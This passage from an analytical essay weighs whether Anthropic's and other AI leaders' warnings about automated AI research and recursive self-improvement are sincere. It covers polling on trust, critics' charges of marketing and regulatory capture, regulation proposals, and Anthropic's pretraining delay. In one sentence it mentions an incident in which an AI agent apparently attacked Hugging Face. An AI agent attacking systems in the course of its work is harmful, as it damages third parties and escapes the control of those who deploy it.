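The warnings differed in how much people could learn from them. The employees named the mechanism in a sentence or two and said little about the harm, which helped them get so many signatures. Coxon's warning, as Axios and Reuters reported it, described only the harm, and it reached tens of millions of people. A resignation is a story about a person who gave something up, so readers can follow it without being told what research is. These are only two cases, though, and Coxon may have explained more in his own words.

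Some readers who looked for an explanation got a wrong one. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the Hugging Face attack as misbehaviour by an agent in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", when Hugging Face was the victim. The same article got recursive self-improvement roughly right and added that it wasn't yet fully autonomous. Business Standard's explanation of the letter was better still, covering what AI already does for its developers and how the gains could compound.

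By August 2026, a reader who wanted to understand the loop could do so much more easily than a year earlier. It is unknown whether many did. A pollster could find out cheaply by asking people who say they followed the news to explain, in their own words, why the companies wanted to slow down.

### Why should anyone believe them?

In a Quinnipiac poll of 30 September, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Most people therefore distrust those best placed to tell them about automated research. This distrust may lead some people to dismiss Amodei's warning as an advertisement and others to take it as a good reason to regulate his company.

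Critics suspect three motives behind the warnings. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asked in June whether the report was "more marketing hype and bluster", and noted that it also made a case for more computing power. Other critics suspect that Anthropic was preparing for its share sale. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow down, and was about to sell shares while boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion. A third group suspects a bid for rules that suit the biggest companies.

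The warnings would be an odd choice as marketing, because telling Washington that your product is dangerous is risky. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models on undefined national security grounds, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order shows how quickly a government can take away customers, though it wasn't about automated research. Amodei had also been giving such warnings for years before there were any shares to sell.

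Investors, however, don't seem to have minded. On the day Amodei announced the delays, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading, to 19 percent above their issue price. A single day's price can move for many reasons. Still, a warning that doesn't bother shareholders is poor evidence of a company's sincerity, because an insincere company could give the same warning without upsetting them.

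Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made the sharpest charge about regulation. He argued that regulating companies that can afford many lawyers lets them write the rules and "close the club behind them", as Freedom Bunker reports. He also objected that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

Anthropic has asked for neither a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws nor protection from lawsuits if it complies, though a company that wanted comfortable rules would probably ask for both. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that federal law should override state law only on the specific safety functions it covers. By November, Amodei wanted states to be free to go further in most areas, including safety, and wrote that obeying the law shouldn't shield a company from liability.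 thezvi, a frequent critic of the company, strongly agreed with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

It is less clear whom the waiting period would favour. Amodei would apply it to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", but he doesn't specify in that passage what the model is compared with. If it must beat every model already in use, the leader has to wait while its rivals catch up, which would hurt Anthropic. If it only has to beat the same company's previous model, every company waits and the leader stays ahead. Amodei also supports export controls on chips, the part of his programme that most clearly hurts competitors and not Anthropic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times accused him of seeking "regulatory monopolies". But someone who sincerely feared an authoritarian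 lead in AI would want those controls too.

Anthropic's defenders can point to what it has given up. Amodei wrote that the company had sacrificed revenue or much of its lead "at many points" for its mission. The best recent example is its six-week delay to pretraining, which he called "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay also went further than Anthropic had promised in June, when it expected to slow down only if others verifiably did so too.

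The record is mixed, though. Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and 60 to 90 for the law, and according to Ta Nea, Reuters saw the difference as a sign of investor pressure. *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, but only after launching Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month. Amodei had said that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year. thezvi writes that the companies haven't fully kept their promise to give evaluators employee-like access, because they still have trade secrets to protect. He concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

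Most of these costs are also self-reported. Outsiders can see when Anthropic releases a model, but they can't easily tell whether the company would have been ready to start a training run in November.

Some critics want companies to prove that their warnings are sincere by making a sacrifice. Häggström supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), under which a company that believes it may destroy the world stops building AI, whatever its rivals do. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against the idea, and thezvi and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have criticised his arguments. A company that gave up its business would be very hard to accuse of marketing. But within a year or so, its staff would know little more than other outsiders about the remaining companies' research.

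Karpf argues that outsiders don't have to settle the question of motive. Even if Amodei means what he says, Karpf would take his writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

The next test of Anthropic's sincerity will come in January. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its safety and security then. Starting training on time would be consistent with both sincere concern and marketing, but waiting longer while competitors release better models would make the marketing explanation much harder to believe.
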